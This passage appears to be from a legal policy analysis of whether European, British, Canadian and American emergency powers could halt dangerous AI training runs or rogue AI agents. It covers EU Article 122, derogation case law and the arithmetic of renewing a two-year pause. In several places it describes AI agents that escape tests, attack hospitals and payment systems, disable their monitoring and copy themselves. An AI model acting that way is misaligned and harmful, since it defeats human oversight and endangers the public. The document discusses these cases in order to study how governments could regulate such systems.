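The EU's courts do not appear to have ruled on the 2025 regulations yet. The European Parliament sued the Council over SAFE in August 2025. Eunews (2025) reports that Parliament's lawyers considered Article 122 the wrong legal basis and thought using it undermined the process's democratic legitimacy. Chieze, in *The European Parliament’s Challenge to SAFE*, finds that the scheme's aims resemble industrial policy, on which Parliament normally has a vote, but expects the Court of Justice to uphold SAFE.

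A victory for Parliament would not necessarily cancel the loans. The European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)* notes that Parliament asked the Court to keep the regulation's effects in place for the time being. The EU has meanwhile continued lending. Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026) reported that the EU approved the loan in October 2026, fourteen months after Parliament sued. An AI company could ask the EU courts to suspend a ban while they considered its case. If they refused, the company might wait years for a ruling, as the importers and protesters did in the American and Canadian cases.

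Russia's central bank has challenged the asset freeze in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts. One of its complaints concerns the right to effective judicial protection. This complaint is understandable, because the regulation prevents courts in the EU from enforcing judgments the bank obtains elsewhere in connection with the freeze. However, the bank can still challenge the regulation itself.

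Earlier litigation is of limited help. In December 2022 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the EU's pandemic borrowing, which relied partly on Article 122. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Impact of the Bundesverfassungsgericht NextGenerationEU’s Judgment on Emergency Energy Regulations* argues that the same reasoning could cover the 2022 energy measures, but adds that the Court of Justice might disagree, particularly in a case brought by ExxonMobil. The Italian Constitutional Court (2025) also asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the energy regulation, but did not ask whether the Council had the power to adopt it.

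### Could an AI ban be an economic measure?

The wording of Article 122 favours the Council. It mentions supply difficulties only as an example, introduced by "in particular", and places no express limit on the type of measure. If AI agents were freezing payments and closing hospitals in several countries, the economic damage would be obvious.

The Council could also point out that a ban on running the agents would have a more direct economic effect than the asset freeze. The freeze prevents economic harm only if Russia would have received the money and spent it on attacks that hurt European businesses. In Case A, stopping the agents would stop the damage. If the Court of Justice upholds the freeze, a company will struggle to argue that Article 122 can never support a prohibition or address a cyber attack.

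The company's best reply would be that almost anything dangerous also causes economic damage, so if such damage were enough, the Council could use Article 122 for public health, policing or war without a vote in Parliament. EU courts determine the legal basis for a measure by its main aim and content, and the main aim of a halt order would be to protect people. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues similarly that the asset freeze is primarily foreign policy and that the Council therefore exceeded its powers.

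A ban would also need to reflect solidarity between member states. Solidarity would be easy to show if AI agents in one country were attacking hospitals in another, and harder if only one country had a problem and could deal with it alone.

Article 122 could probably support a ban of a few weeks on running a particular model during a cross-border attack. A ban on training is more doubtful, because a training run that has harmed nobody is not yet causing economic difficulties. The asset regulation does cover conduct that "threatens to pose" such difficulties, but Russia had been attacking Ukraine for almost four years when the Council adopted it, so the Council was not relying on a forecast alone. The two-year pause in Case C would be harder still to defend, since the EU, too, would have time to pass an ordinary law.

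### An emergency law for keeping borders open

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act is a response to the pandemic, when member states closed their borders to one another. These closures worsened shortages of essential products such as face masks, according to an explanatory text published by Luxembourg's Conseil d'État (2026). The Act is meant to prevent that from happening again. It has applied only since 29 May 2026, so there is little experience of how it works.

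*Regulation (EU) 2024/2747* defines a crisis as an exceptional, unexpected and sudden event, natural or man-made, of extraordinary nature and scale. It must have, or be able to have, a severe effect on the EU's internal market and must disrupt supply chains or the free movement of goods, services and people. The preamble gives large-scale cyber attacks as an example. The Council can respond by activating either of two modes if the Commission proposes it.

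| | Vigilance mode | Emergency mode |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A threatened crisis that could become an internal market emergency within six months | A crisis that severely disrupts free movement, or that disrupts supply chains and is likely to lead to conflicting national measures |
| Duration | Up to six months, renewable for up to six months at a time | Up to six months, renewable for up to six months at a time |
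| Main tools | Monitoring of supply chains, voluntary requests for information, joint purchasing | Requests for information or priority production, faster product approvals, joint purchasing, limits on national restrictions |

The periods are long compared with Britain's 30 days, but the powers are weak. In emergency mode the Commission can ask a company to prioritise producing scarce goods, but the company can refuse. The Commission can fine the company only if it accepts the request and then deliberately or very carelessly fails to comply, and the fine cannot exceed €100,000. According to *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?*, the Commission's original proposal would have let it force companies to prioritise orders, but legislators removed this power.

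Requests for information are a little firmer, because a company must either answer or explain why it can't, normally within 20 working days. But the Commission may ask only about production capacity, stocks, expected output and supply disruptions. It could ask a manufacturer how many servers it could deliver to hospitals, but it couldn't ask a developer what its model was doing.

None of these tools would stop an AI system, and the limits on national restrictions could make it harder for a government to do so. Suppose the Council has activated emergency mode and listed cloud computing as a "crisis-relevant" service because hospitals depend on it. The French government then disconnects the data centre in Marcoussis, and a Belgian hospital loses access to its records. The Act forbids member states to restrict cross-border services if doing so causes shortages of crisis-relevant services, so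 the data centre's operator could argue that France had broken EU law.

During an emergency, the Act also forbids restrictions that have no time limit. A German police order that lasted until the danger had passed might therefore need an end date. The two governments could reply that they were stopping an attack, not restricting trade, and that the Act leaves national security to them. They would probably win in Case A, especially if their orders were short and narrow.

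### Case A in three countries

Suppose copies of the agents are running in Frankfurt, Marcoussis and Dublin, and hospitals and payment systems are failing in six countries. The German, French and Irish authorities would have to act first, each under its own country's law. The Commission and the Council could then adopt a regulation under Article 122 to stop the agents from moving to a country that had not acted.

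The Russian asset regulation shows roughly how fast the EU can act. The Commission proposed it on 3 December 2025, the Council adopted it nine days later, and it took effect on 14 December. Governments could move faster if hospitals were failing, perhaps by voting in writing within a day or two, but even that might be too slow.

The regulation could forbid anyone in the EU from running the agents or the model behind them, and require cloud companies to search for copies. The asset regulation similarly required financial institutions to report their Russian holdings to the Commission within about three months, but cloud companies would need to report within hours.

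National authorities would have to enforce the ban. The asset regulation sets no penalties of its own, which may be good enough for large banks that member states already supervise closely, but a small hosting company might be less cooperative. The Council could require member states to introduce penalties. Even then, a member state whose police had no power to enter a data centre might need a new national law before it could impose the ban by force.

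The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act would do much less. Hospital failures would not be enough to activate its emergency mode unless the attack also disrupted trade or movement between member states. The Act also excludes financial services, including payments. If the agents had also stopped ports or freight companies, the Council could activate emergency mode. The Commission could then help governments buy replacement equipment and find suppliers, but this would not stop the agents.

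The EU can also act under the AI Act, which since August 2026 has allowed the Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. That power covers models on the EU market, so emergency instruments would mainly be needed for unreleased models, training runs and the computers themselves.

### What member states keep

The Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Governments therefore keep control of their police, armed forces and intelligence services, and can use their own emergency laws without the EU's permission. This is why France could rely on its doctrine of exceptional circumstances in Case A, and the German states could rely on their police laws.

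But the Court of Justice made clear in 2020 that a government can't escape EU law merely by saying that national security is at stake. Those cases were about laws that made telecoms companies store or hand over their customers' data. The Court has also limited how much governments can keep secret. In a 2013 case on the free movement of EU citizens, it held that authorities must tell the person at least the essence of the grounds against them. *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) describes how Hungary withheld from foreigners why it considered them a security threat.

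These cases on secrecy concern individuals, but an AI company would probably claim the same right if a halt order hurt its business in other member states. A European government might then struggle to defend a letter as uninformative as the one Anthropic says it received from the US Commerce Department in June 2026.

Governments are also less free to act against an online service based in another member state. Under an EU directive from 2000, a company established in Ireland normally answers to the Irish authorities. France can restrict its service to protect public security, but it must usually ask Ireland to act first and notify the Commission. In urgent cases it can skip these steps and explain itself afterwards, so the directive would not delay France in Case A. France would find it much harder to show that urgency if it wanted to block an Irish-based company's model because of a forecast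 that Ireland did not accept.

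## Does a predicted AI catastrophe count as an emergency?

A government probably could not use general emergency law in Case B, the training run that evaluators consider dangerous, if its only evidence were a forecast. Courts accept that a state may act before a disaster happens, but they have usually had evidence beyond a forecast, such as earlier killings, a known group of attackers or a volcano already emitting ash.

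The answer depends on whether a risk can be an "event or situation", how imminent and how likely the harm must be, and who judges the evidence.

### Is the training run itself the emergency?

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that "threatens serious damage", so an emergency can exist before any damage occurs. Ministers could argue that the emergency in Case B is the training run, which is happening now in a particular building and "may cause" loss of life. They would then need to show only that the run was under way, not that a catastrophe was close.

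This is a reasonable reading of the words, but it would cover far too much. Antibiotic resistance and ageing dams also exist today and may cause many deaths. If every dangerous situation were an emergency, ministers could rule by regulation on many subjects whenever they thought the need was urgent.

Part 1 of the UK Act, which covers planning, also counts against treating a predicted catastrophe as an emergency. It requires councils and emergency services to assess "the risk of an emergency occurring". A company's lawyers would argue that a risk of an emergency is therefore not itself an emergency, and that a forecast gives officials a reason to plan but not to regulate.

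California's wording is easier than Canada's for a government to apply to a predicted AI catastrophe, because "extreme peril" ordinarily describes a danger that has not yet caused harm. A training run that is proceeding normally doesn't look much like Canada's "urgent and critical situation", even if its result might be terrible.

### How near and how likely must the harm be?

Part 1 of the British Act requires plans for when an emergency "is likely to occur". Part 2 allows emergency powers only if one "is about to occur" or has already begun. Since Parliament used both phrases in the same Act, a judge would probably read "about to" as narrower than "likely to". It would cover a flood expected tomorrow, but few people would describe something expected within six months as about to happen.

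The British Act is less strict about likelihood, because the words "may cause" set no minimum probability. In Germany, Article 35 of the Basic Law requires near certainty, but police law accepts a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. That rule could support action in Case B, but Germany's Constitutional Court limited it in 2006, in a case about police searching personal records for hidden terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The court held that the general threat of terrorism was not enough and that police needed facts pointing to a concrete danger. A general fear of advanced AI would presumably be insufficient for the same reason.

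| Law | Key trigger words | Could it cover Case B? |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act | An event or situation that "threatens serious damage" and has occurred, is occurring or "is about to occur" | Doubtful. The damage need only be possible, but a risk spread over months is hard to describe as "about to occur". |
| California: Emergency Services Act | Disaster or "extreme peril" that requires the combined forces of a mutual aid region | Possible, and more likely than under the other laws. But neighbouring counties could do little about a training run, so the mutual aid requirement is a problem. |
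| Canada: Emergencies Act | An "urgent and critical situation of a temporary nature"; for a public welfare emergency, a real or imminent accident or similar event | Probably not. The cabinet would need reasonable grounds to believe that the accident was imminent. |
| Germany: Article 35 and state police law | A grave accident expected "with near certainty"; a concrete danger | Not under Article 35. Possible under police law, but only with facts about the particular run. |
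| France: 1955 law, 2026 security alert and exceptional circumstances | Imminent danger; a serious and present threat; urgent and indispensable measures | Not under the 1955 law. The alert might apply but includes no power to halt. The doctrine might allow a short stop if Parliament could not act in time. |

### What courts have accepted

The leading European cases on future threats concern Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a state suspend its obligation to respect some rights (known as derogation) in a war or other "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The British Act has a different test, so these cases would not settle whether an AI emergency was "about to occur", but they are the best evidence of how judges treat a disaster that hasn't happened.

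In *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights considered Ireland's decision in July 1957 to detain a man without trial because of violence by the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The court defined an emergency as a crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community, and it accepted that Ireland faced one even though public institutions were still working more or less normally. The government feared future violence, but it had specific reasons to expect it from a known organisation. The IRA was a secret army operating on both sides of the border, and its attacks had increased steadily since the previous autumn. It had just carried out a deadly ambush, and 12 July, when tensions in Northern Ireland are often high, was days away.

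Greece failed to make a similar case in 1969. The colonels who had seized power two years earlier claimed to have saved the country from a communist takeover. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the court did, rejected this claim. It required an emergency to be actual or imminent, to affect the whole nation and to threaten the organised life of the community, and it required normal measures to be "plainly inadequate". Loss of control over a very capable model could meet the second and third requirements if it happened, and a government with no AI law could argue that normal measures were inadequate. But the government would struggle to show that the disaster was imminent, and judges may remember that the colonels also justified their actions by a disaster that nobody else could observe.

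The most useful court case for a government in Case B followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The UK derogated from the right to liberty to detain foreign terrorism suspects it could not deport. Ministers admitted at the time that they had no immediate intelligence of a specific threat to the country. In December 2004 the judges of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, still accepted by eight to one that there was an emergency.

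Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, had misgivings. But he thought that predictions about human behaviour were always uncertain, that reasonable people could disagree about them, and that a prediction could be reasonable even if the event never happened. In his view, ministers were right to err "on the side of safety". If judges applied the same reasoning to AI, evaluators would not have to prove that the model would escape.

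Lord Hoffmann disagreed that there was an emergency, because he thought terrorists could kill many people without threatening the country's institutions or its existence as a civil community. A catastrophe in which people permanently lost control of AI would meet even that strict test, if it happened. Lord Hoffmann accepted the evidence of terrorist plots, but mentioned the widespread scepticism about intelligence assessments after the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Judges could easily be similarly sceptical of AI evaluations, which have a much shorter record than intelligence work.

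In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights agreed with the majority and held that imminence does not require a state "to wait for disaster to strike". Courts should judge the threat mainly on the facts known at the time, but they may consider later information, such as the London bombings of July 2005, which showed that the danger was real. The judges found it striking that no other Convention state had derogated over al-Qaeda, but left each government to assess its own situation. A British government would therefore not lose merely because it saw an AI emergency before its neighbours did.

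Both courts still ruled against the UK, because it had detained only foreigners when British suspects posed a similar threat. Companies can't expect the same protection as people imprisoned without trial, but a government that stopped one developer's training run while a rival continued an equally dangerous one would have to justify treating them differently.

These two rulings help a government in Case B less than the phrase about waiting for disaster suggests. Al-Qaeda had already killed thousands of people, so the judges only had to accept that it might do something similar in Britain. In Case B the government is predicting a kind of disaster that has never happened. The International Court of Justice considered similar fears in 1997, after Hungary abandoned a dam project on the Danube because of possible environmental damage. The court said that a distant danger could count as imminent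 if it was certain to happen, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain. That was a dispute between states about a treaty, but the reasoning is sensible. Greater certainty can make up for a distant date, but the evaluators in Case B can't say when the disaster would happen or be certain that it will.

### Who judges the evidence?

Lord Bingham thought that courts should defer more to ministers on more political questions, and he put the existence of an emergency "very much at the political end of the spectrum". Lord Hope added that courts should examine a government's decision more closely when it takes away someone's liberty than when it concerns social or economic policy. A halt order mainly affects a company's business and property, so British judges would probably defer more to ministers in Case B than they did over the detentions.

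A Canadian cabinet should expect less deference from the courts, as the rulings on the 2022 emergency showed, and so should a French prime minister who relied on exceptional circumstances. But if either halted an AI model on good evidence, they would not lose in court merely because the model later turned out to be safe.

Judges also need access to the evidence. In the British detention case, a specialist tribunal read secret intelligence that the detainees could not see. Ministers might also want to keep evidence secret in Case B, since criminals could learn from a detailed evaluation how to misuse the model. But they would have much less reason to hide it from the developer, which already has the model and can repeat most of the tests. The company's experts could then challenge the government's experts directly, perhaps in a closed courtroom. A decision reached this way would take longer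 than a minister's but would be much better informed.

### When does a halt order need a derogation?

A halt order would seldom need a derogation under Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights first checks whether a measure fits within the ordinary limits of the right concerned. The rights to property and freedom of expression both allow restrictions for reasons such as public safety, so a halt order that has a proper legal basis and is proportionate can satisfy both.

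That makes Case B considerably easier, at least in human rights law. The government would have to prove only that its reasons justified the burden on the company, not that there was a threat to the life of the nation. It would still need to meet the conditions for using its own country's emergency law.

The government would need to derogate from the Convention if it detained engineers without charge to stop them from restarting the run. The Convention lists every permitted reason for depriving someone of liberty, and preventing a predicted disaster is not one of them. The UK argued in *A. and Others* that judges should balance liberty against the need to protect the public from terrorism, but the court refused to add to the list.

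A state that derogates must tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what measures it has taken and why. The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires and must respect the state's other international obligations. The bans on torture, slavery and retrospective punishment are among the protections a state can never suspend. It also cannot suspend the right to life, except for deaths in lawful acts of war. Canada and California are outside this system because neither Canada nor the United States is a party to the Convention.

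Most European governments, including the British, French and German ones, imposed Covid lockdowns without derogating. Alan Greene argued on the blog Strasbourg Observers in April 2020 that these governments should have used Article 15, because critics of emergency powers overlook how such powers can also protect people. His argument has some force for AI, because a government that stretches the ordinary limits on property rights to justify an extreme order may be able to rely on the stretched limits in calmer times, whereas a derogation is openly exceptional. However, *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* argues that states misuse Article 15 for long, entrenched emergencies, so a derogation would not guarantee a short halt.

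### A 5% catastrophe and a 90% outage

A numerical example shows why the law can be stricter about the greater danger. In the example, a minister receives two warnings on the same morning. The first is that a training run has a 5% chance of causing mass casualties within a year. The second is that criminals have a 90% chance of disabling a region's hospitals for a week, starting tomorrow. The assumed death tolls are 100,000 for the catastrophe and 200 for the outage.

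Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives 5,000 expected deaths from the catastrophe and 180 from the outage, so the catastrophe is about 28 times worse on this measure. Part of the difference arises because the catastrophe estimate covers a year and the outage estimate covers a week. But the catastrophe is still worse over the 30 days that British emergency regulations can last. If the 5% risk is spread evenly over the year, a catastrophe has about a 0.42% chance of happening in those 30 days, which gives roughly 420 expected deaths.

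A minister who cared only about expected deaths would deal with the training run first, but government lawyers would much rather defend an order about the hospitals. The Act expressly covers disruption to health services, and an outage expected tomorrow is plainly "about to occur". The need to act is urgent, and everyone would know within two days whether the warning had been right. With the training run, there is a 95% chance that nothing would happen all year even without government action, and nobody could say which day the emergency began.

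The 5% figure is also much weaker evidence than it looks. Officials can base a 90% estimate for the hospitals on intercepted messages and earlier attacks by the same criminals. The 5% is the evaluators' judgment, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. The two dangers would have equal expected deaths if the probability of an AI catastrophe were only 0.18%. If the company's expert estimated 0.1%, a judge who accepted that figure would conclude that the threat to the hospitals was greater.

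The size of a catastrophe still matters legally. Under the British Act, it matters mainly when a court considers whether an order is proportionate, after ministers have shown that there is an emergency. On the German sliding scale, it helps determine whether there is a danger at all. The German approach suits rare disasters better, provided that courts insist on real evidence, because otherwise an official could justify almost any order by imagining a large enough death toll.

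### Forward-looking words and disagreeing experts

The best argument for covering Case B is that legislators chose words such as "threatens", "may cause" and "peril" so that governments could prevent disasters as well as respond to them. A government that waited until an AI model was finished might also never be able to contain it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

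The best argument against treating a predicted AI catastrophe as an emergency is that experts disagree about how likely it is and cannot say when it would happen. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote with the support of some 30 countries, noted that some experts consider losing control of AI implausible and others consider it likely. The report came out in February, before the Hugging Face attack, but that attack did not show how likely a much larger loss of control is.

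Hansard (2026) records a similar range of views in a House of Lords debate that January. Lord Fairfax feared that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive as early as 2030. He said Anthropic's chief executive had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. He thought there might be five years left to act, and Baroness Cass feared there were fewer. Baroness Bennett was sceptical and saw a great deal of hype about human-level AI. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that there was considerable debate about the timing and that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years.

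If ministers declared an AI emergency, the company's lawyers would quote Lord Leong's answer in court. They would probably also quote the warning that prompted the debate, in which the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI. The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drew up in the 1980s to explain a UN human rights treaty, rule out emergency measures based merely on "apprehension of potential danger". They don't bind British courts, but the House of Lords considered them in the detention case.

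Even people who want governments to restrain AI admit that it is hard to predict when a catastrophe would happen. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours stopping the development of more advanced AI, writes that there are no clear "points of no return" and that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to start a catastrophe. He also cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needed 1,000 times more computing power than a developer had, the lower rate would close the gap in about six years and the higher rate in about 20 months. Barnett concludes that governments should act early because of this uncertainty. That is sensible advice for a parliament writing a law, but a minister who must show that an emergency is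 about to occur can't rely on it.

The argument against coverage is stronger when ministers have only a general forecast. The forward-looking words help them show what kind of harm counts, but not that the harm is near. But disagreement alone should not defeat the ministers' argument, because Lord Bingham accepted that informed people could differ about a threat. Experts who disagree about AI in general may still agree about test results from one model. Case B therefore becomes much stronger if the government has evidence about the run it wants to stop.

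### Evidence that would strengthen Case B

The most direct evidence would come from tests on saved copies of the unfinished model. The model's behaviour would be more persuasive than its benchmark score because, as Barnett notes, benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk. Evaluators might find, for example, that a saved copy repeatedly disabled its monitoring and copied itself to another machine. Because a single alarming result in an artificial test would be easy to challenge in court, a second team should repeat the tests, and both teams should record how often the behaviour occurred and whether they had prompted it.

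A previous incident would help to show that the danger was more than theoretical. If agents built on an earlier model from the same developer had escaped from a test and attacked outsiders, as happened before the Hugging Face break-in, the government could argue that a more capable successor might do worse. It could then point to a trend somewhat like the one Ireland showed in 1957. An incident can also create an emergency itself, which makes preventive action easier. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* guide lists a 2024 judgment, *Domenjoud v. France*, about preventive home curfews on people suspected of involvement in violence during a climate summit. France imposed the curfews under a state of emergency that followed terrorist attacks.

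The developer could supply some of the best evidence. Several companies have published safety policies that define dangerous levels of capability and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. If a company declared that its unfinished model had reached one of these levels, it could hardly argue in court that the government had invented the danger. It could still argue that its safeguards were adequate, so the government would need evidence that they were missing or had failed. But if a declaration could quickly lead to an emergency order, companies would have a reason to set their thresholds higher or delay testing.

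Finally, the government should find out when the training run will end. It can't say when a catastrophe would happen, but the developer knows roughly when it will finish training and when it plans to connect the model to the internet or to other software. Ministers could argue that the emergency is the existence of a finished, dangerous and easily copied model. If training is due to end in ten days, that situation is "about to occur", even if the deaths it may cause are months away. This argument deals with the lack of a date better than any forecast could, but no court has ruled on it, and it would fail without strong evidence that the finished model would be dangerous.

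Even with this evidence, ministers would be wise to start with a modest order. They could require the developer to pause the run for two weeks, keep the saved copies secure and let evaluators finish their tests. A judge could uphold that much more easily than an order to abandon the model, and the company would lose only two weeks if the tests found nothing dangerous.

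## Can powers that expire in weeks support a pause lasting years?

Powers that expire in weeks probably can't support a pause lasting years. Case C would stop all training above a compute threshold for two years, but British emergency regulations last only 30 days. Ministers can renew them if they show each time that the need is still urgent. With each renewal, it becomes harder to explain why Parliament hasn't passed an ordinary law instead. Emergencies declared under California's statute or the US National Emergencies Act can last for years, but California's governor can't stop a training run in Texas, and the president probably has no emergency power to stop one anywhere in the country.

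### Why emergency laws expire

Ministers in an emergency act on poor information and with little debate, so they will get some things wrong. A sunset clause limits how long a mistake can last. It also requires supporters of a measure to find a majority to keep it, instead of leaving opponents to find one to end it. Legislators may also agree to a broad power more quickly if they know it will expire in a month. Emergency powers had time limits even in the Roman republic, which appointed dictators to deal with crises, normally for no more than six months.

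Powers that expire in weeks work well for floods and strikes, which usually end within that time. People who want to restrain AI for longer are worried about a problem that will last until somebody solves it. Barnett describes a regime that would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and has no end date. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) summarises a plan called *A Narrow Path*, which would prevent the development of superintelligence for two decades.

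Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for less than Case C. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". However, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants regulators to block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Such a block would last until the developer met that condition, however long it took.

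A law can stay in force until the problem it addresses is solved, as the EU's freeze on Russian central bank assets shows. British and Canadian emergency powers expire on a set date, even if the problem remains.

A compute limit would also have to fall during the pause, because algorithms keep improving. Barnett cites improvements of 3 to 60 times a year. At those rates, a government would have to lower the limit by a factor of between 9 (3 × 3) and 3,600 (60 × 60) over two years to hold capability constant. Frequent renewals would help with this, because ministers could adjust the limit each time. Barnett thinks governments would probably also need to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

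### Counting the renewals

The table treats two years as 730 days and assumes that each period starts as soon as the last one ends. It counts the two houses' votes separately. Canada appears three times because the length of a period there depends on the type of emergency.

| Law | Calculation | Renewals | Votes to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act | 730 ÷ 30 = 24.3, so 25 sets of regulations | 24 | 50 |
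| Canada: public order emergency | 730 ÷ 30 = 24.3, so 25 periods | 24 | 50 |
| Canada: international emergency | 730 ÷ 60 = 12.2, so 13 periods | 12 | 26 |
| Canada: public welfare emergency | 730 ÷ 90 = 8.1, so 9 periods | 8 | 18 |
| France: state of emergency | 12 days by decree, then 718 days by statute | At least 1 | At least 2 |
| US: National Emergencies Act | 730 ÷ 365 = 2 periods | 1 | 0 |

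The British figure is a minimum. If ministers made each new set of regulations a week early, to give Parliament time to approve it before the old set lapsed, each renewal would add only 23 days, and the pause would need 32 sets and 64 votes. The House of Lords could also end the pause by itself, because both Houses must approve every set and the Commons can't override the Lords on regulations the way it eventually can on most bills.

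A small risk of losing each vote adds up. If each House had a 98% chance of approving each set, and the votes were independent, the chance of winning all 50 would be about 36% (0.98 to the 50th power). The votes wouldn't be independent, since mostly the same people would be voting each month, and a government with a secure majority would have better odds. But it would have to keep that majority for two years on a subject where experts disagree.

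The legal conditions are a bigger obstacle than the votes. Ministers must meet all the conditions in the UK Act again for each renewal, including urgency. Scottish Government guidance describes emergency powers as suitable when "there is not sufficient time to legislate in the usual way". By the second month of a pause, both Houses would have debated it and voted on it, so they would evidently have had time to start work on a bill. A court might accept two or three renewals while Parliament worked on the bill, but it is hard to imagine a court accepting 24.

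A Canadian cabinet would have much the same difficulty. According to Justice Canada, the cabinet can continue a public order emergency only after the required consultation and if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the emergency continues. The situation must also be "of a temporary nature", which would be hard to argue in its twentieth month.

In France, a state of emergency can last beyond 12 days only if Parliament passes a statute extending it. That statute can set a much longer period, although the Constitutional Council has said the length must not be excessive. The 1955 law on states of emergency contains no clear power to stop AI training. But Parliament could put that power in the statute it would have to pass anyway, and then it wouldn't need the state of emergency.

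American law is at the other extreme, since a president could keep an emergency going for two years by publishing one notice, without Congress ever voting in favour. Under the U.S. Code, each House of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency every six months, which would mean four votes in each House over two years. But the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* explains that in practice Congress treats these votes as optional. The president would still need another statute that let him stop the training.

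### Emergencies that lasted for years

France has had an emergency about as long as Case C. The government declared it on 14 November 2015, the night of the terrorist attacks in Paris, and it ended on 1 November 2017, two weeks short of two years. Parliament extended it six times, by between two and about seven months each time.

On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande said that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and a week later Parliament extended the emergency by six months. In December the Prime Minister, Manuel Valls, resigned to run for president. Because an extension lapses soon after a government resigns, Parliament had to pass another one within two weeks.

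When the emergency ended, many of its powers remained in ordinary law. A statute of October 2017 let the authorities close places of worship, confine suspects to a municipality and, with a judge's permission, search homes to prevent terrorism. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021.

France's two years of renewals are weak evidence that a pause on AI training could be renewed for as long. French legislators kept renewing the emergency partly because there were more attacks. If an AI pause worked, nothing would happen, and every quiet month would make it look less necessary. The French emergency also mainly affected a few thousand people whom officials suspected or searched, whereas Case C would stop some of the world's richest companies from doing their main work.

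California's pandemic emergency lasted even longer, almost three years, from 4 March 2020 to 28 February 2023. But the state dropped its general limits on businesses in June 2021, and by the summer of 2022 only about 5% of the provisions in the governor's emergency orders were still in force, according to his office. California is therefore a precedent for a three-year emergency, but not for closing an industry that long.

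In the United States, President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents have renewed it every year since. The renewals attract little attention because the sanctions that depend on them are now a normal part of foreign policy. Congress can end such an emergency if the president agrees, as it did with the Covid emergency in April 2023. But in 2019 it voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

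### Too short or too long

A pause under emergency law could lapse while the danger remained. Michigan came close to this with Covid in October 2020, when its Supreme Court ruled that the governor's emergency orders had no legal basis while the virus was still spreading. Within days, the state's health department issued similar rules on masks and gatherings under a public health statute. Most countries have no equivalent statute for AI, so developers could restart their training runs the day after a pause lapsed.

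Even if a pause were renewed every time, the possibility that it might lapse could make it work badly. A developer that could count on the pause for only a month would have good reason to keep its chips and staff ready for a restart. If it knew that the pause would last two years, it might rent the chips out or move people to other work. Foreign governments would also have little reason to stop their own companies in return for a pause that might end in three weeks. Their cooperation matters because the slowdown needed to make the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China, as Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause.

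The opposite failure is an emergency that never ends, which can damage democracy as well as the industry concerned. Officials rarely want to be blamed for lifting a restriction just before a disaster. Some companies might also want the pause to continue, particularly if they already had a profitable model on the market and their rivals needed a large training run to catch up. Since nobody has agreed on what would show that a more capable model was safe, a government could always say the evidence was not good enough yet.

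Shortening the renewal period reduces the risk of a permanent emergency but makes an accidental lapse more likely. Lengthening it does the reverse.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2004 that renewing emergency powers against terrorism should require increasingly large majorities. The executive could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two months would need 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a majority of the National Assembly can extend an emergency for up to three months the first time, but later extensions need 60%.

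Under Ackerman's rule, Case C would need about 12 approvals after the first two weeks (716 days ÷ 61 = 11.7), nine of them requiring an 80% vote. If that percentage applied to all 650 members of the House of Commons, each of the nine would need 520 votes. The Labour government elected in 2024 started with 411 MPs, so it would have needed at least 109 votes from other parties every two months for a year and a half.

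Requiring the opposition's support to continue an emergency would make a partisan one very difficult to maintain. It would also give ministers a strong reason to pass an ordinary law early.

One objection is that just over 20% of legislators could end a measure that everyone else thought necessary. Ackerman assumed that the state would regain control after an attack, so the need for special powers would shrink over time. With AI, the danger might grow during the emergency because algorithms and chips keep improving. The law would then require the most agreement when the pause mattered most. A few companies would also find it easier to persuade a fifth of a legislature than half of it.

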